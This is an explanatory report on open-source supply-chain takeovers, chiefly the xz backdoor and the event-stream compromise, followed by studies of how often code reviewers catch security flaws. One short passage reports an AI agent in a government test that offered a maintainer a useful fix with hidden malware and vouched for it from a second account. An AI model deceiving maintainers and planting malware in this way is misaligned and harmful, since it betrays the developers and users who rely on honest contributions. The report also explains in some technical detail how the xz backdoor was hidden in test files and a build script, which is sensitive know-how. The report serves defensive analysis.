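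Jia Tan never had complete control of xz. According to Collin's facts page, only Collin could change the main website and the original code server, and he still received mail sent to the shared address. The arrangement probably gave Jia Tan time rather than secrecy. They used some of that time in March 2024 to publish a misleading fix after a testing tool reported errors caused by the backdoor. The arrangement did not help them against Andres Freund, the Microsoft engineer who found the backdoor, because he wrote to Debian and a private list of distribution security teams instead of the shared address.

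### Where the timelines disagree

Przymus and Durieux date several of these steps differently from Cox.

| Step | Cox | Przymus and Durieux |
|---|---|---|
| First patch to the mailing list | 29 October 2021 | 29 October 2021 |
| First work accepted | 7 February 2022 | 22 February 2022 |
| GitHub organisation | Jia Tan joined, 28 October 2022 | Jia Tan created it, 12 December 2022 |
| New contact address | 30 November 2022 | 12 December 2022 |
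| First release by Jia Tan | 18 March 2023 | 13 December 2022 |
| Web page moved to GitHub | 19 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 |
| First backdoor commit | 23 February 2024 | 22 January 2024 |

Only the last few rows affect the story much. Jia Tan's first release matters because whoever packs the archive decides what users receive, and Collin contradicts both dates for it. In March 2023, Jia Tan signed the tag marking the commit on which version 5.4.2 was based, but Collin made and signed the archive himself. Jia Tan's own archives in that series began with version 5.4.3. Persson noted on a Fedora mailing list that Fedora added Jia Tan's signing key on 4 May 2023, when it updated to 5.4.3. That fits the account of Collin, who was in the best position to know.

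Jia Tan had commit access for about four months before building a release archive, and then published clean archives for most of a year. After the attack, Collin checked the archives up to version 5.4.6 and found nothing malicious.

Collin's notes support Przymus and Durieux on when the backdoor began. He identifies a commit from January 2024 as the first preparation for it. Cox's date is when Jia Tan added the hidden code itself.

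### event-stream: access for the asking

Dominic Tarr had written more than 450 packages for npm, the JavaScript registry. One of them, event-stream, helps programs process data piece by piece. In 2018 it had about two million downloads a week, although Tarr had not contributed significantly to it since 2014, according to Wayne, who later analysed the incident.

Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, and the security company Snyk reconstructed the takeover:

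1. On 5 August 2018, someone using the name Antonio Macias published a small, harmless package called flatmap-stream.
2. By 4 September, a stranger called right9ctrl had offered to help maintain event-stream and to add a function that Tarr had said in 2015 he would welcome. Tarr gave them commit access and the right to publish new versions on npm.
3. right9ctrl made a few harmless changes, such as improving the examples.
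4. On 9 September, right9ctrl made event-stream depend on flatmap-stream, and allowed it to use later compatible versions.
5. On 5 October, a new version of flatmap-stream appeared with malicious code inside. npm then supplied it automatically to programs that used event-stream.

A careful reviewer of event-stream would have found nothing wrong at step 4, because flatmap-stream, the package that right9ctrl added, was still clean. right9ctrl later released version 4.0.0 without flatmap-stream, so the newest code looked harmless. Programs set to use the version 3 series still received the compromised version.

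The code targeted users of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. It stole the keys to accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* explains that the code did nothing on other developers' machines, which helped it go unnoticed. On 29 October a programmer reported an odd warning about an outdated encryption function, which the attacker had used to unpack the code. Another user traced the problem to event-stream on 20 November, and npm removed the package six days later. By then, Copay had shipped the malicious code to its users.

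Accounts differ on how right9ctrl persuaded Tarr to hand over event-stream. According to *The event-stream vulnerability* by CNCF TAG Security, a security group for cloud software, right9ctrl made a series of useful contributions before the handover. Arvanitis and colleagues list the individual commits and place them after it. Their account is more detailed and fits better with Tarr's recollection, reported in iTnews' *Unknown dev gets rights to popular module, adds crypto stealer*, that the stranger emailed him and asked to take over. If they are right, the harmless commits served as cover and did little to earn Tarr's trust.

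Tarr was glad to be rid of the package. He wrote in *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018) that he had made it for fun and no longer used it, and that "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package". He compared the job to his promotion from dishwasher to cook, which brought far more responsibility for an extra 50 cents an hour. He had shared publishing rights before, as npm programmers commonly did, and right9ctrl had seemed to him to be trying to help.

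Offering to relieve Tarr of the work was enough to gain control of event-stream. right9ctrl seems to have needed neither a campaign of complaints nor years of good patches, because Tarr wanted to leave and had no reason to make a volunteer wait. Collin still cared about xz and kept reading the code, which may be why Jia Tan had to work much harder.

### Approaches to the OpenJS Foundation, and later cases

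Two weeks after the xz backdoor became public, the heads of two open-source organisations warned that others might be trying the same thing. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, had received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders asked the foundation to update a popular project to fix critical vulnerabilities, which they did not describe, and to make them maintainers, although they had done little work on it. Ginn and Arasaratnam, in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, report that the foundation gave none of them access. Its staff also saw a similar pattern in two JavaScript projects outside the foundation and alerted the project leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

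Ginn and Arasaratnam found that the people who sent these emails strongly resembled Jia Tan. Bachmeyer (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, a message to a security mailing list, was less convinced, because Jia Tan had sent patches for some time before becoming a maintainer, whereas these people asked for access straight away. Bachmeyer suspected that they were ordinary criminals who had heard about the technique but lacked the patience to copy it. That seems the better reading, though Ginn and Arasaratnam don't say when the emails arrived, and nobody has shown that the senders planned to insert anything harmful.

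No publicly documented takeover from 2025 or 2026 seems to involve an attacker as patient as Jia Tan. Reports from 2026 are mostly about stolen accounts. The closest cases resemble event-stream. Antipov (2026), in *Идеальный open-source* ("Ideal open source"), reports that attackers took over abandoned packages for the Arch Linux distribution and published malicious updates, and that Arch's developers switched off a popular feature in response. Because the packages were abandoned, the attackers did not need to win anyone's trust.

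Przymus and Durieux expect language models to reduce the work of building a convincing record, which may make patient attacks easier. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), an AI agent in a UK government test offered a project a useful fix with hidden malware and vouched for it from a second account, but the maintainer refused it.

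### Signs that were visible at the time

Ginn and Arasaratnam list warning signs, including persistent requests from little-known people, endorsements from other unknown people, files that nobody can read and a false sense of urgency. They also advise maintainers to notice when a conversation makes them feel inadequate. Anyone reading the xz mailing list in June 2022 could have seen the endorsements, the urgency and the attempts to make Collin feel guilty.

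But these signs pointed to Kumar and Ens more than to Jia Tan. Impatient users are common in open source, and Collin had no particular reason to think Jia Tan, whom they wanted to promote, was behind them. The unreadable files would not have stood out either. A compression library needs damaged and oddly compressed files for its tests, and xz had included such files long before Jia Tan arrived.

Before version 5.4.5 was released, Collin did notice that its archive recorded the wrong file owners and permissions, probably because Jia Tan had run the standard packing command instead of the project's own. Jia Tan would not admit to this simple mistake, even though doing so would have ended Collin's questions. Collin compared the archive with one he had made himself, correctly found no other difference and let the release go ahead. The evasive answer looks worse now than it could have then, because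 many honest people also dislike admitting mistakes.

People have also found false clues in hindsight. After the attack, they searched the time zones recorded in Jia Tan's commits for signs of deception. They suspected one commit that carried Collin's name but an unexpected time zone. Collin explains that he had written much of the code and that he and Jia Tan had agreed to put the commit in his name. Another supposed clue is an early patch that replaced the function safe_fprintf with the less safe fprintf. Ginn and Arasaratnam think Jia Tan wanted to see who would notice. They may be right, but a beginner could have made the same change.

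Securelist points out that Jia Tan committed the malicious code in February and March 2024 outside their usual working hours. Someone watching commit times could have noticed this, but only once the attack had begun, and honest volunteers also work odd hours before a release.

### How many honest newcomers look the same

*Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) measured how unusual Jia Tan's promotion was by comparing xz with 19 other projects that supply parts of systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems. Of 1,996 people who had proposed changes on GitHub, 40 had merged at least one of their own changes without anyone else reviewing it. Nineteen of those 40 had done so less than two years after their first contribution. Nealon then excluded people who had first contributed more than four years earlier and a few whose dates made no sense, which left four.

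Jia Tan was one of them and began merging their own work after ten months. The other three were honest. One became the main maintainer after meeting the previous one in person. This contributor began merging their own changes after only two months and merged 43 of them, compared with Jia Tan's 24. Another had contributed for years under an email address that GitHub did not connect to the new account. The third had an email address at the same company as the project's maintainer.

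Three honest matches among about 2,000 people may sound like a low rate of false alarms. It isn't low if patient insiders are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of contributors who are patient insiders, $s$ the share of insiders who show the pattern and $f$ the share of honest contributors who show it. The probability that someone who shows the pattern is an insider is

$$P = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

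In Nealon's data, $f$ is about 0.15%. If every insider shows the pattern, so $s = 1$, and one contributor in 10,000 is an insider, then $P$ is about 6%. If the share is one in 100,000, $P$ falls below 1%, and about 150 honest people show the pattern for every insider who does. Nobody knows the true share. Assuming $s = 1$ is also generous, because Nealon chose the pattern after studying Jia Tan, and an attacker who knew about it could wait longer or use a sock puppet to approve the changes.

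Nealon cleared the honest three largely with information from outside their recent record, such as a meeting, an employer or an older email address. Officials at the government summit described by Hamer and colleagues likewise wanted to know who had worked on the software they used. Ginn and Arasaratnam suggest asking whether anyone has met a maintainer at an event or working group. Such questions would have been awkward for Jia Tan, but they are also awkward for many honest volunteers. A commenter on LWN (2024) gave the example of zlib-ng, a widely used compression library whose leader was virtually unknown. The commenter knew and trusted this person, but asked how anyone else could tell them apart from Jia Tan.

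### Who Jia Tan was

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person. Fortune (2024) called the attack probably state-sponsored, and its length and technical quality make that plausible, but no published evidence proves it. Securelist found only one public clue to a location, a Singapore IP address that Jia Tan may have used. The address belonged to a commercial service that hides its customers' real locations.

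Securelist suggests three explanations. A small team may have planned the attack from the start, or one person may have run all the accounts. Or Jia Tan may have been an honest developer whom someone recruited or manipulated in early 2024, and Kumar and Ens were just impatient users. In that case, reviewers in 2022 would have found no sign of bad intent because there was none yet.

A longer plan seems more likely. In June 2023, an account called Hans Jansen contributed the ifunc code that the backdoor later needed. Jansen then disappeared from the project, and returned in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the version with the backdoor. It would be quite a coincidence if Jansen had no part in the attack, although Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the original contribution was genuine. Even so, Jansen's behaviour is evidence of a plan only from the middle of 2023. The evidence for 2021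 and 2022 is mostly what Kumar and Ens did.

Researchers can study only the attackers who were caught. A developer noticed right9ctrl's code because it set off a warning, and Freund noticed Jia Tan's because it slowed down his logins. Studies would miss any insider who wrote code without such side effects, or who gained access and has not used it yet, so the known cases cannot show how rare patient insiders are.

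## How the xz backdoor was hidden and found

The backdoor in xz versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on a machine through its login server without logging in. Jia Tan built it from several pieces and put each where reviewers would think it was ordinary, be unable to read it or not see it. Andres Freund found the backdoor because it made logins half a second slower.

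### Why a login server loaded a compression library

Administrators usually manage Linux servers remotely through OpenSSH. Its server program, sshd, checks each user's key or password. OpenSSH does not use xz itself, but Freund's disclosure explains that Debian and several other distributions modified sshd to notify systemd when it was ready. The modification used systemd's library, libsystemd, which depended on liblzma, the compression library in xz. Starting sshd therefore loaded liblzma into the same process, where its code could interfere with sshd's. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS did not modify sshd in this way.

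The packagers of OpenSSH and the developers of systemd could have reviewed this arrangement, and they would have seen a useful patch and a library with rather too many dependencies. After the attack, someone on a Fedora mailing list asked why so many network services had to load three compression libraries to exchange simple messages with systemd. Jones (2024), a Red Hat engineer who had helped package xz for Fedora, called this "a very real issue".

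Before the backdoor was found, systemd's developers had already accepted a change that would apparently have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it. A programmer proposed on 29 February 2024 that libsystemd stop linking to liblzma, and the developers accepted the change on 5 March. Cox's timeline includes a suggestion that the prospect of this change made the attacker hurry. The first backdoored release came out on 24 February, before the proposal. However, systemd's developers had mentioned the idea in late January, so the suggestion is possible but unproven.

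### A speed improvement that ran early

liblzma calculates checksums, which are short numbers that reveal whether data is damaged. The fastest way to calculate one depends on the processor. In June 2023, the Hans Jansen account sent patches that used a feature called ifunc, short for indirect function. With ifunc, a library contains several versions of a function, and a small piece of code called a resolver chooses one of them when the program starts.

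Cox (2024), in *The xz attack shell script*, explains why an attacker would want this. When a program starts, it needs a table of the addresses of the library functions it will call. Many distributions make the system fill in the whole table at startup and then lock it, so that an attacker who breaks in later cannot redirect the calls. Resolvers run before the table is locked, so a malicious one can change it, and the security measure ensures that it can do so every time the program starts.

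Collin reviewed the ifunc change closely. He merged the first patches and reworked the final one, which Jia Tan then merged. He would have seen an established technique that made xz slightly faster. In his notes on Tukaani, he says only that the code later needed some genuine fixes. Like one of Wu and Lu's immature vulnerabilities, the change was harmless on its own. Collin has since removed ifunc from xz.

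### A program disguised as test data

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added several binary files to xz's test folder, two of which contained the attack. According to the folder's README, written long before Jia Tan arrived, people had made many of the test files by hand, so there was no better source code "than the files themselves".

The first file, bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz, hid a short script. Jia Tan had damaged the file by swapping tabs with spaces and hyphens with underscores. Decompressing it gave an error, as expected of a file labeled corrupt, but undoing the swaps repaired it. The second file, good-large_compressed.lzma, was valid and contained a longer script and the compiled backdoor. Gynvael Coldwind, a security researcher who published an analysis the day after the disclosure, found that its decompressed contents alternated between 1,024 bytes of filler and 2,048 bytes of real data.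 The short script removed the filler, joined the rest together and undid a simple cipher. A reader of the analysis suggested that the filler was meant to make the file look like a test of partly compressible data.

Nobody seems to have reviewed these files before they went in. Kekäläinen (2025), a Debian developer, notes in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian packaging practices?* that Jia Tan committed them directly, with no explanation in the commit message. Kekäläinen thinks another xz developer might have noticed that no test code came with them. Freund also wrote that version 5.6.0 did not use the files in any test. But Collin points out in his notes that the project's test script automatically tries to decompress whatever is in the folder. Adding a file therefore added a test, so the missing code was a weaker clue than it seems.

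Reviewers had a better opportunity on 9 March, when Jia Tan replaced both files. In the commit message, Jia Tan said that the originals had come from random data on their own machine, and that the new ones used a constant seed (a fixed starting number for a random generator) so that they would be easier to reproduce. If a program had generated the files, it would have been easier to read than the files themselves, and a reviewer could have asked for it.

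### The script that was only in the archive

The test files did nothing until other code extracted the backdoor from them and put it into liblzma. Jia Tan kept that code out of the version history.

Like many older projects, xz generates its build scripts with a set of programs called Autotools, and only the release archive includes these scripts and some of their supporting files. Collin's facts page confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the archives for both bad versions. In each, Jia Tan put an altered copy of a standard supporting file called build-to-host.m4. It worked like this:

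1. When someone built xz, the altered file searched the source code for a certain pattern of characters. Only the damaged test file matched, so the script never had to mention that file by name.
2. It undid the swaps, decompressed the short script and ran it.
3. The short script extracted the longer script from the second test file and ran that.
4. The longer script checked the build. It stopped unless the target was 64-bit Linux on an Intel-compatible processor, the build used the GNU compiler and linker, and ifunc was on. It also looked for signs that someone was making a Debian or RPM package. (Fedora and several other distributions use RPM.)
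5. If everything matched, it extracted the compiled backdoor and edited the build instructions so that it became part of liblzma.

Freund thought the packaging check was probably there to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce, since a programmer who compiled xz outside a package build would have got a clean library.

Distribution packagers could have compared the archive with the version history, and some do. Antonio Russo told Debian's developers that he usually did so when packaging software (quoted in a message in *Validating tarballs against git repositories*, 2024). But the comparison would have produced a huge list of legitimate differences. In Kekäläinen's comparison for version 5.8.1, a clean release from 2025, the archive contains two generated scripts, of 26,434 and 11,524 lines, that are not in the version history. It also contains a genuine build-to-host.m4, so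 the presence of a file with that name would not have been suspicious either.

Comparing the file with the original build-to-host.m4, which the GNU project publishes, would have been more useful. The two differed by only about thirty lines. Even so, Cox considers the changes "fairly plausible", because the language of these files is hard to read. The only obvious oddity was the version number, 30 instead of 3. Kekäläinen says that a very experienced Autotools user might have noticed it, but that checking every such file against other copies would take an unreasonable amount of work. Jones likewise doubted that Fedora's packagers would have found the problem even if they had spent days inspecting the archive.

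The version history did contain a faint trace of the altered file. On the security mailing list where Freund had announced the backdoor, sjw (2024) pointed to a commit that made the version-control system ignore build-to-host.m4. According to Collin's notes, the commit was correct, because the ordinary build tools create a file of that name anyway.

Developers disagree about how much the difference between the release archive and the version history mattered. Vincent Bernat, quoted in another message in the Debian discussion, thought that Jia Tan would have put the script in the version history if Debian had built from there. In the LWN comment *A backdoor in xz*, mdeslaur (2024) agreed that nobody would have noticed it. Another commenter, epa, replied that the attacker could have done that but chose not to, presumably because a commit would be more visible. epa's argument is persuasive because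 Jia Tan committed unreadable data but kept the readable part, however obscure, out of the version history.

### What happened during a login

Once sshd had loaded the altered liblzma, the resolver started the backdoor. The backdoor first checked that the program was sshd and that nobody seemed to be debugging it. It then waited for the system to look up RSA_public_decrypt, a function sshd uses when it checks a user's key, and replaced the function's address in the table with the address of its own code.

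From then on, every login with an RSA key, a common type, went through the backdoor. If the login data was signed with the attacker's secret key, the backdoor ran the command hidden in that data before sshd had checked who was logging in. According to Przymus and Durieux, the attacker could also log in with any password. The backdoor passed everyone else's requests on to the real function, so their logins still worked. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* notes that nobody has seen the attacker send a command, so what they planned to do with the access is unknown.

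### One full stop

Jia Tan also sabotaged the xz command's support for Landlock, a security feature unrelated to sshd. Landlock lets a Linux program give up permissions it does not need, so that an attacker who takes over the program can do less damage. The build process checks whether the system offers Landlock by compiling a tiny test program. If the test program fails to compile, the build process assumes that Landlock is unavailable and leaves out support for it.

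On 26 February 2024, Jia Tan wrote a patch to make this test stricter. One line of the new test program contained only a full stop. That is not valid C, so the program could never compile, and xz would never use Landlock. Velvindron (2024), on the same security list, quotes the commit message, which describes a sensible improvement and doesn't mention switching Landlock off.

The commit record lists Jia Tan as the author and Collin as the committer, the person who added the change to the history. In his timeline, Cox considers whether Jia Tan forged Collin's name but thinks it more likely that Collin missed the full stop. Collin's notes support this. He found no sign of forged committers, and he recalls that people had discussed the need for the patch. He was expecting a change like this one, and it was almost entirely correct.

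The damage was small. sjw found the fault in the files for CMake, an alternative build system, and knew of no distribution that built xz with it. Cox places the fault in the script that most distributions use to build xz, but sjw could not reproduce the problem there. The fault was only in version 5.6.1. Collin corrected it on 30 March and described the test as sabotaged. In his later notes, he wrote that one commit from 2023 "really is just space change, no dots".

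### Where review failed

| Piece | Who reviewed it | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| sshd loading liblzma | Packagers and systemd developers | None: each change was harmless |
| ifunc | Collin, who rewrote part of it | Closest to a missed flaw, but there was no flaw yet |
| Test files | Apparently nobody | Nobody reviewed the change, and a reviewer would probably have missed it |
| Altered build script | Nobody, because it was not in the version history | The code that reviewers could see was not what Jia Tan shipped |
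| Landlock fault | Collin | The reviewer missed the flaw |

The Landlock fault is the only clear case in which a competent reviewer had the harmful text in front of him and approved it. The login backdoor did not depend on this fault. Jia Tan mostly avoided review of the backdoor, so a reviewer much better at spotting flaws in patches would probably have made little difference.

### An alarm that Jia Tan explained away

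Jia Tan wanted distributions to adopt version 5.6.0 quickly and sent Jones insistent emails about updating Fedora. Developers often want people to use their latest work, and Jones, who had sent similar messages to packagers about other software, did not find the emails strange.

On 4 March, nine days after the release, Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory errors, began reporting errors in Red Hat's distributions. Red Hat Bugzilla's *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* records a set of tests in which the number of errors rose from 0 to 112. liblzma was writing to memory it should not have touched. The cause was a bug in the backdoor, which was written for a memory layout that some programs did not have.

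Fedora's packagers reported the Valgrind errors to Jia Tan, as the maintainer. The errors seemed to involve ifunc, which was causing real problems at the time. Gentoo users, who did not have the backdoor, had reported crashes on the day 5.6.0 came out. sjames (2024), in *xz-utils segfaults when built with -fprofile-generate*, traced similar crashes to a possible fault in how the GNU compiler handled ifunc. This gave Jia Tan a believable explanation for the Valgrind errors. On 5 March they committed two real fixes for the ifunc problem, and on 8 March a supposed fix for the Valgrind errors that was unrelated to their cause. The next day they replaced the test files with versions containing a corrected backdoor and released 5.6.1.

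While they waited, Fedora's packagers switched ifunc off to stop the errors, which unknowingly disabled the backdoor too. When version 5.6.1 came out, Fedora 40 was in its beta phase, when packagers avoid unnecessary changes, so it kept this safe build. The development version that would become Fedora 41 moved to 5.6.1 and switched ifunc back on. Jones wrote that they "got lucky" with Fedora 40, but not with 41.

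An automatic check detected a problem caused by the backdoor within days, but did not identify the cause. The packagers asked the maintainer they expected to know the code best, who was the person who had planted the backdoor.

### Half a second

Freund develops the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft and describes himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. Over several weeks, he had noticed Valgrind errors involving liblzma and unusually heavy processor use during logins on machines running Debian's development version. He measured a failed login at 0.807 seconds with the backdoored library and 0.299 seconds without it. The backdoor spent most of the extra time searching lists of function names in memory.

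The backdoor was also hard to study because it stayed inactive when it found settings that are normally present only when a person is at the keyboard. The delay therefore disappeared when Freund first started sshd by hand instead of through systemd. He brought it back by clearing those settings. He then recorded the processor's path through the program with the backdoor active and inactive, looked for the point where the two paths diverged, and used a debugger to examine what happened just before it.

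Freund at first thought someone had tampered with Debian's package, and he sent a preliminary report to Debian's security team. He then found the extra script in xz's own archives and the hidden data in its test files. He thought it more likely that Jia Tan was involved than that someone had broken into Jia Tan's computer, since Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. He therefore did not report the problem to the xz project, where the Valgrind reports had gone. Debian reverted to an older version on 28 March, and Freund published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0.

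Collin then had to find out what else Jia Tan had done. He published a first draft of his review in April and finished it on 29 May, when he also released clean versions of xz. Besides reading the commits, he regenerated the compiled translation files in several archives and got identical copies. He could not do the same for the PDF manuals, which contain the time of their creation, so he checked that they looked normal and were about the right size. He did not review the folder of GitHub settings. He also realised that Jia Tan had used one of Collin's comments about a compression setting as an excuse to update part of the backdoor. The review took about two months, although xz is a small program and Collin knows it better than anyone.

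### Openness or luck

Some people see Freund's discovery as a success for open source. He did not work on xz, but he could trace the fault from a slow login to the library, then to the build script and the test files, without asking anyone's permission. Others could help immediately, and before the first announcement Florian Weimer had isolated the injected code and Vegard Nossum had written a script that looked for signs of the backdoor on a machine. Kekäläinen argues that hiding a backdoor in closed software is relatively trivial and that customers who suspect one must take the company's word. A customer of closed software with Freund's suspicions could have measured the delay and examined the compiled program, but would probably have had to ask the company about it, perhaps even the person responsible for the backdoor.

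Przymus and Durieux write that "a stroke of luck" helped Freund find the backdoor. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) credits his diligence "and maybe luck". Kekäläinen prefers open source but thinks the backdoor would probably have gone unnoticed for months or years without the login delay. Coldwind asks how many other backdoors remain undiscovered if people found this one by accident.

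The delay made Freund suspicious, and openness then let him prove the attack quickly. Anyone could have read the archive and the test files during those 34 days, but nobody is known to have raised an alarm from reading them. mdeslaur commented that people spotted the backdoor easily because the archive did not match the history, but Freund noticed the delay first, and the mismatch helped him explain it.

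Still, Freund's discovery was only partly luck. The backdoor had to work on many machines, in programs that its author could not test, while experienced developers measured and debugged them. Jia Tan's code also had flaws. Version 5.6.1 repeats one check for Linux five times in a row, and Cox describes another that does nothing because of missing spaces. Code like this was likely to cause some visible problem. But a visible problem may not be enough to expose a backdoor. Jia Tan had already explained away the Valgrind errors and fixed them, and might have fixed the delay too if Freund had reported it to them. Luck is therefore the better account of how the backdoor came to light, although a test did raise the alarm and people believed the wrong explanation for it.

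### Where the bad versions went

The bad versions mostly reached people who run unfinished or very new software:

- **Debian** added 5.6.0 to its unstable branch on 26 February and to its testing branch on 5 March. It did not reach the stable release.
- **Fedora** had it in its development version and briefly in Fedora 40, until packagers switched ifunc off there.
- **openSUSE** also distributed packages containing the backdoor.
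- **Kali**, a Debian-based distribution for security testing, issued an update, according to a list of advisories collected by Linux Compatible.
- **Arch** and **Gentoo** issued advisories too, but their sshd did not load liblzma, so the known attack would not have worked there.

Jia Tan was still trying to spread the backdoor on 28 March, the day Freund reported it privately, and asked Ubuntu to take version 5.6.1 from Debian. Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using the backdoor. But Debian stopped building packages on 30 March so it could reinstall its build machines, in case the backdoor had infected them.

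Withdrawing the packages did not remove every copy. On 12 August 2025, the security company Binarly reported finding the backdoor in images on Docker Hub, a public website where people share ready-made software environments. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) lists 12 Debian images from the time of the attack and 24 more that other people had built on them. Four of those 24 were still the latest version under their name. Binarly checked only a small, hand-picked part of the site, which held nearly 12 million collections of images. It looked only at Debian because Debian keeps its old images there, and it did not search for images built on the 24.

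Debian's maintainers left the 12 images in place when Binarly asked them to remove them, saying that people should use current ones. Binarly accepted that the practical danger is limited, because an attacker would need the secret key and a network connection to a copy running sshd. But anyone who builds on one of these images still gets the backdoor, more than a year after every affected distribution withdrew it.

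## How often reviewers catch security flaws

Lasse Collin read Jia Tan's Landlock patch, missed the stray full stop and approved it. One miss cannot show how often reviewers overlook security flaws. Researchers have tried to measure that in two ways. Some plant flaws in code and ask developers to review it. Others search a project's old reviews for flaws that reviewers caught or missed.

Experiments give the more trustworthy catch rates, but those rates vary widely. In two experiments, developers who were not told to look for security problems caught one planted flaw 65% of the time and another only 3%. Neither experiment tested the situation at xz, where a colleague the reviewer trusted submitted the harmful patch.

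### A famous flaw and an obscure one

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, describes an online experiment with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers told all participants that the aim was to improve code review, but did not mention security. Each participant reviewed about 140 lines of new Java code for managing employees' vacations. The code failed to check information that users typed in, and participants received one of two versions at random.

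In one version, the program pasted an employee's ID straight into a database command, so someone who typed part of a command instead of an ID could change what the database did. Programmers call this SQL injection, and it is a standard textbook example. In the other version, the program let an employee buy a negative number of vacation days, which would leave the company owing the employee money. A reviewer needs no special knowledge of security to see why that is bad, but there is no famous example to bring it to mind.

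After the first review, the researchers told all participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. Those who had missed it could then look again.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Caught at first | Caught after the warning | Never caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
| Negative number of days | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues write that developers were seven times more likely to detect the SQL injection. That figure compares odds, the number of developers who caught the flaw divided by the number who missed it. The catch rate was about three times as high.

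The warning helped 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number. Many in the first group evidently knew about SQL injection and had been reading for something else. One said they were at first "looking mainly for good programming practices". A general warning helped much less with the negative number because reviewers still had to work out what an attacker might do.

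Inattention does not seem to explain the difference. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug in both versions, and about half of each group found it. People who found the bug were not significantly more or less likely to find the vulnerability. Still, eight of the people who missed the negative number said they had taken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, so reviewers may think they are done once they have found one mistake.

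Participants did better if they reviewed code often or usually thought about security when writing it, but years of professional experience made no significant difference. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) mentions a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some reviewers may therefore catch more flaws partly because they report more problems overall.

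### Telling reviewers what to look for

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested in *Less is More* whether instructions and checklists help reviewers catch security flaws. Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website, which had two flaws. If the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's private details to a log that other people might read. The program also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break.

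The researchers said nothing about security to one group. They told the other three that they were interested in security problems and explained what a vulnerability was. One of those three also received a checklist of 22 general questions, and another received a checklist of seven questions chosen to suit this code. Both checklists covered the two flaws.

| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Caught private details in the log | Caught MD5 |
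|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Across both flaws, the instruction raised the catch rate from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times as high. That is a large effect for a couple of sentences. Braz and colleagues describe it as an eightfold increase in probability, but that figure is again a ratio of odds. The one person who caught the log problem without an instruction worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about this mistake.

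More surprisingly, the checklists added little. Some participants did not know that MD5 was unsafe, so a question about the password method could lead them to the right line without helping them recognize that the method was a bad choice. Others ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review.

However, the groups were too small to show that checklists are useless. The catch rate for MD5 was 7 percentage points higher with the tailored checklist, with a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to +28, so the experiment could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit of 20 points. The checklists made no difference for the log problem.

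Most reviewers are probably like the group that was told nothing about security. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 developers which problems they looked for in reviews, and only nine mentioned security. When asked about security directly, 111 said they always considered it. Some may have thought it too obvious to mention, but the experiments suggest that many developers think of security only when reminded. They also have little incentive to look, since 122 said nobody acknowledged them for considering security in reviews.

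A reminder may work less well in daily use than it did in the experiment. The participants reviewed one piece of code, which contained flaws. A maintainer who sees the same reminder on every patch will almost always find no flaws, and may soon stop noticing the reminder.

The experiments differed from ordinary reviewing in other ways too. Participants knew they were in a study and had no responsibility for the code. Braz and colleagues accept that people might read more carefully in their own projects, where the stakes are higher. Maintainers also know their own code better, but they have a queue of other patches. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment completed it, and they may have been unusually keen. It is hard to say whether these differences make the catch rates too high or too low. The effect of the instruction is more reliable than the rates, because the researchers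 assigned people to the groups at random.

Everyone in both experiments received flawed code, so the researchers could not measure how often these reviewers would reject sound code. A security instruction might make reviewers better at spotting flaws, or it might make them more suspicious of all code.

### Flaws caught and missed in real projects

Old reviews contain real patches by authors who had no idea that anyone would study them. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, used reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system for laptops. They compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security flaw with 374 in which a flaw got through. The proportions differed greatly between types of flaw:

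| Type of flaw | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parts that run at the same time | 182 | 23 |
| Failure to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty control over who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

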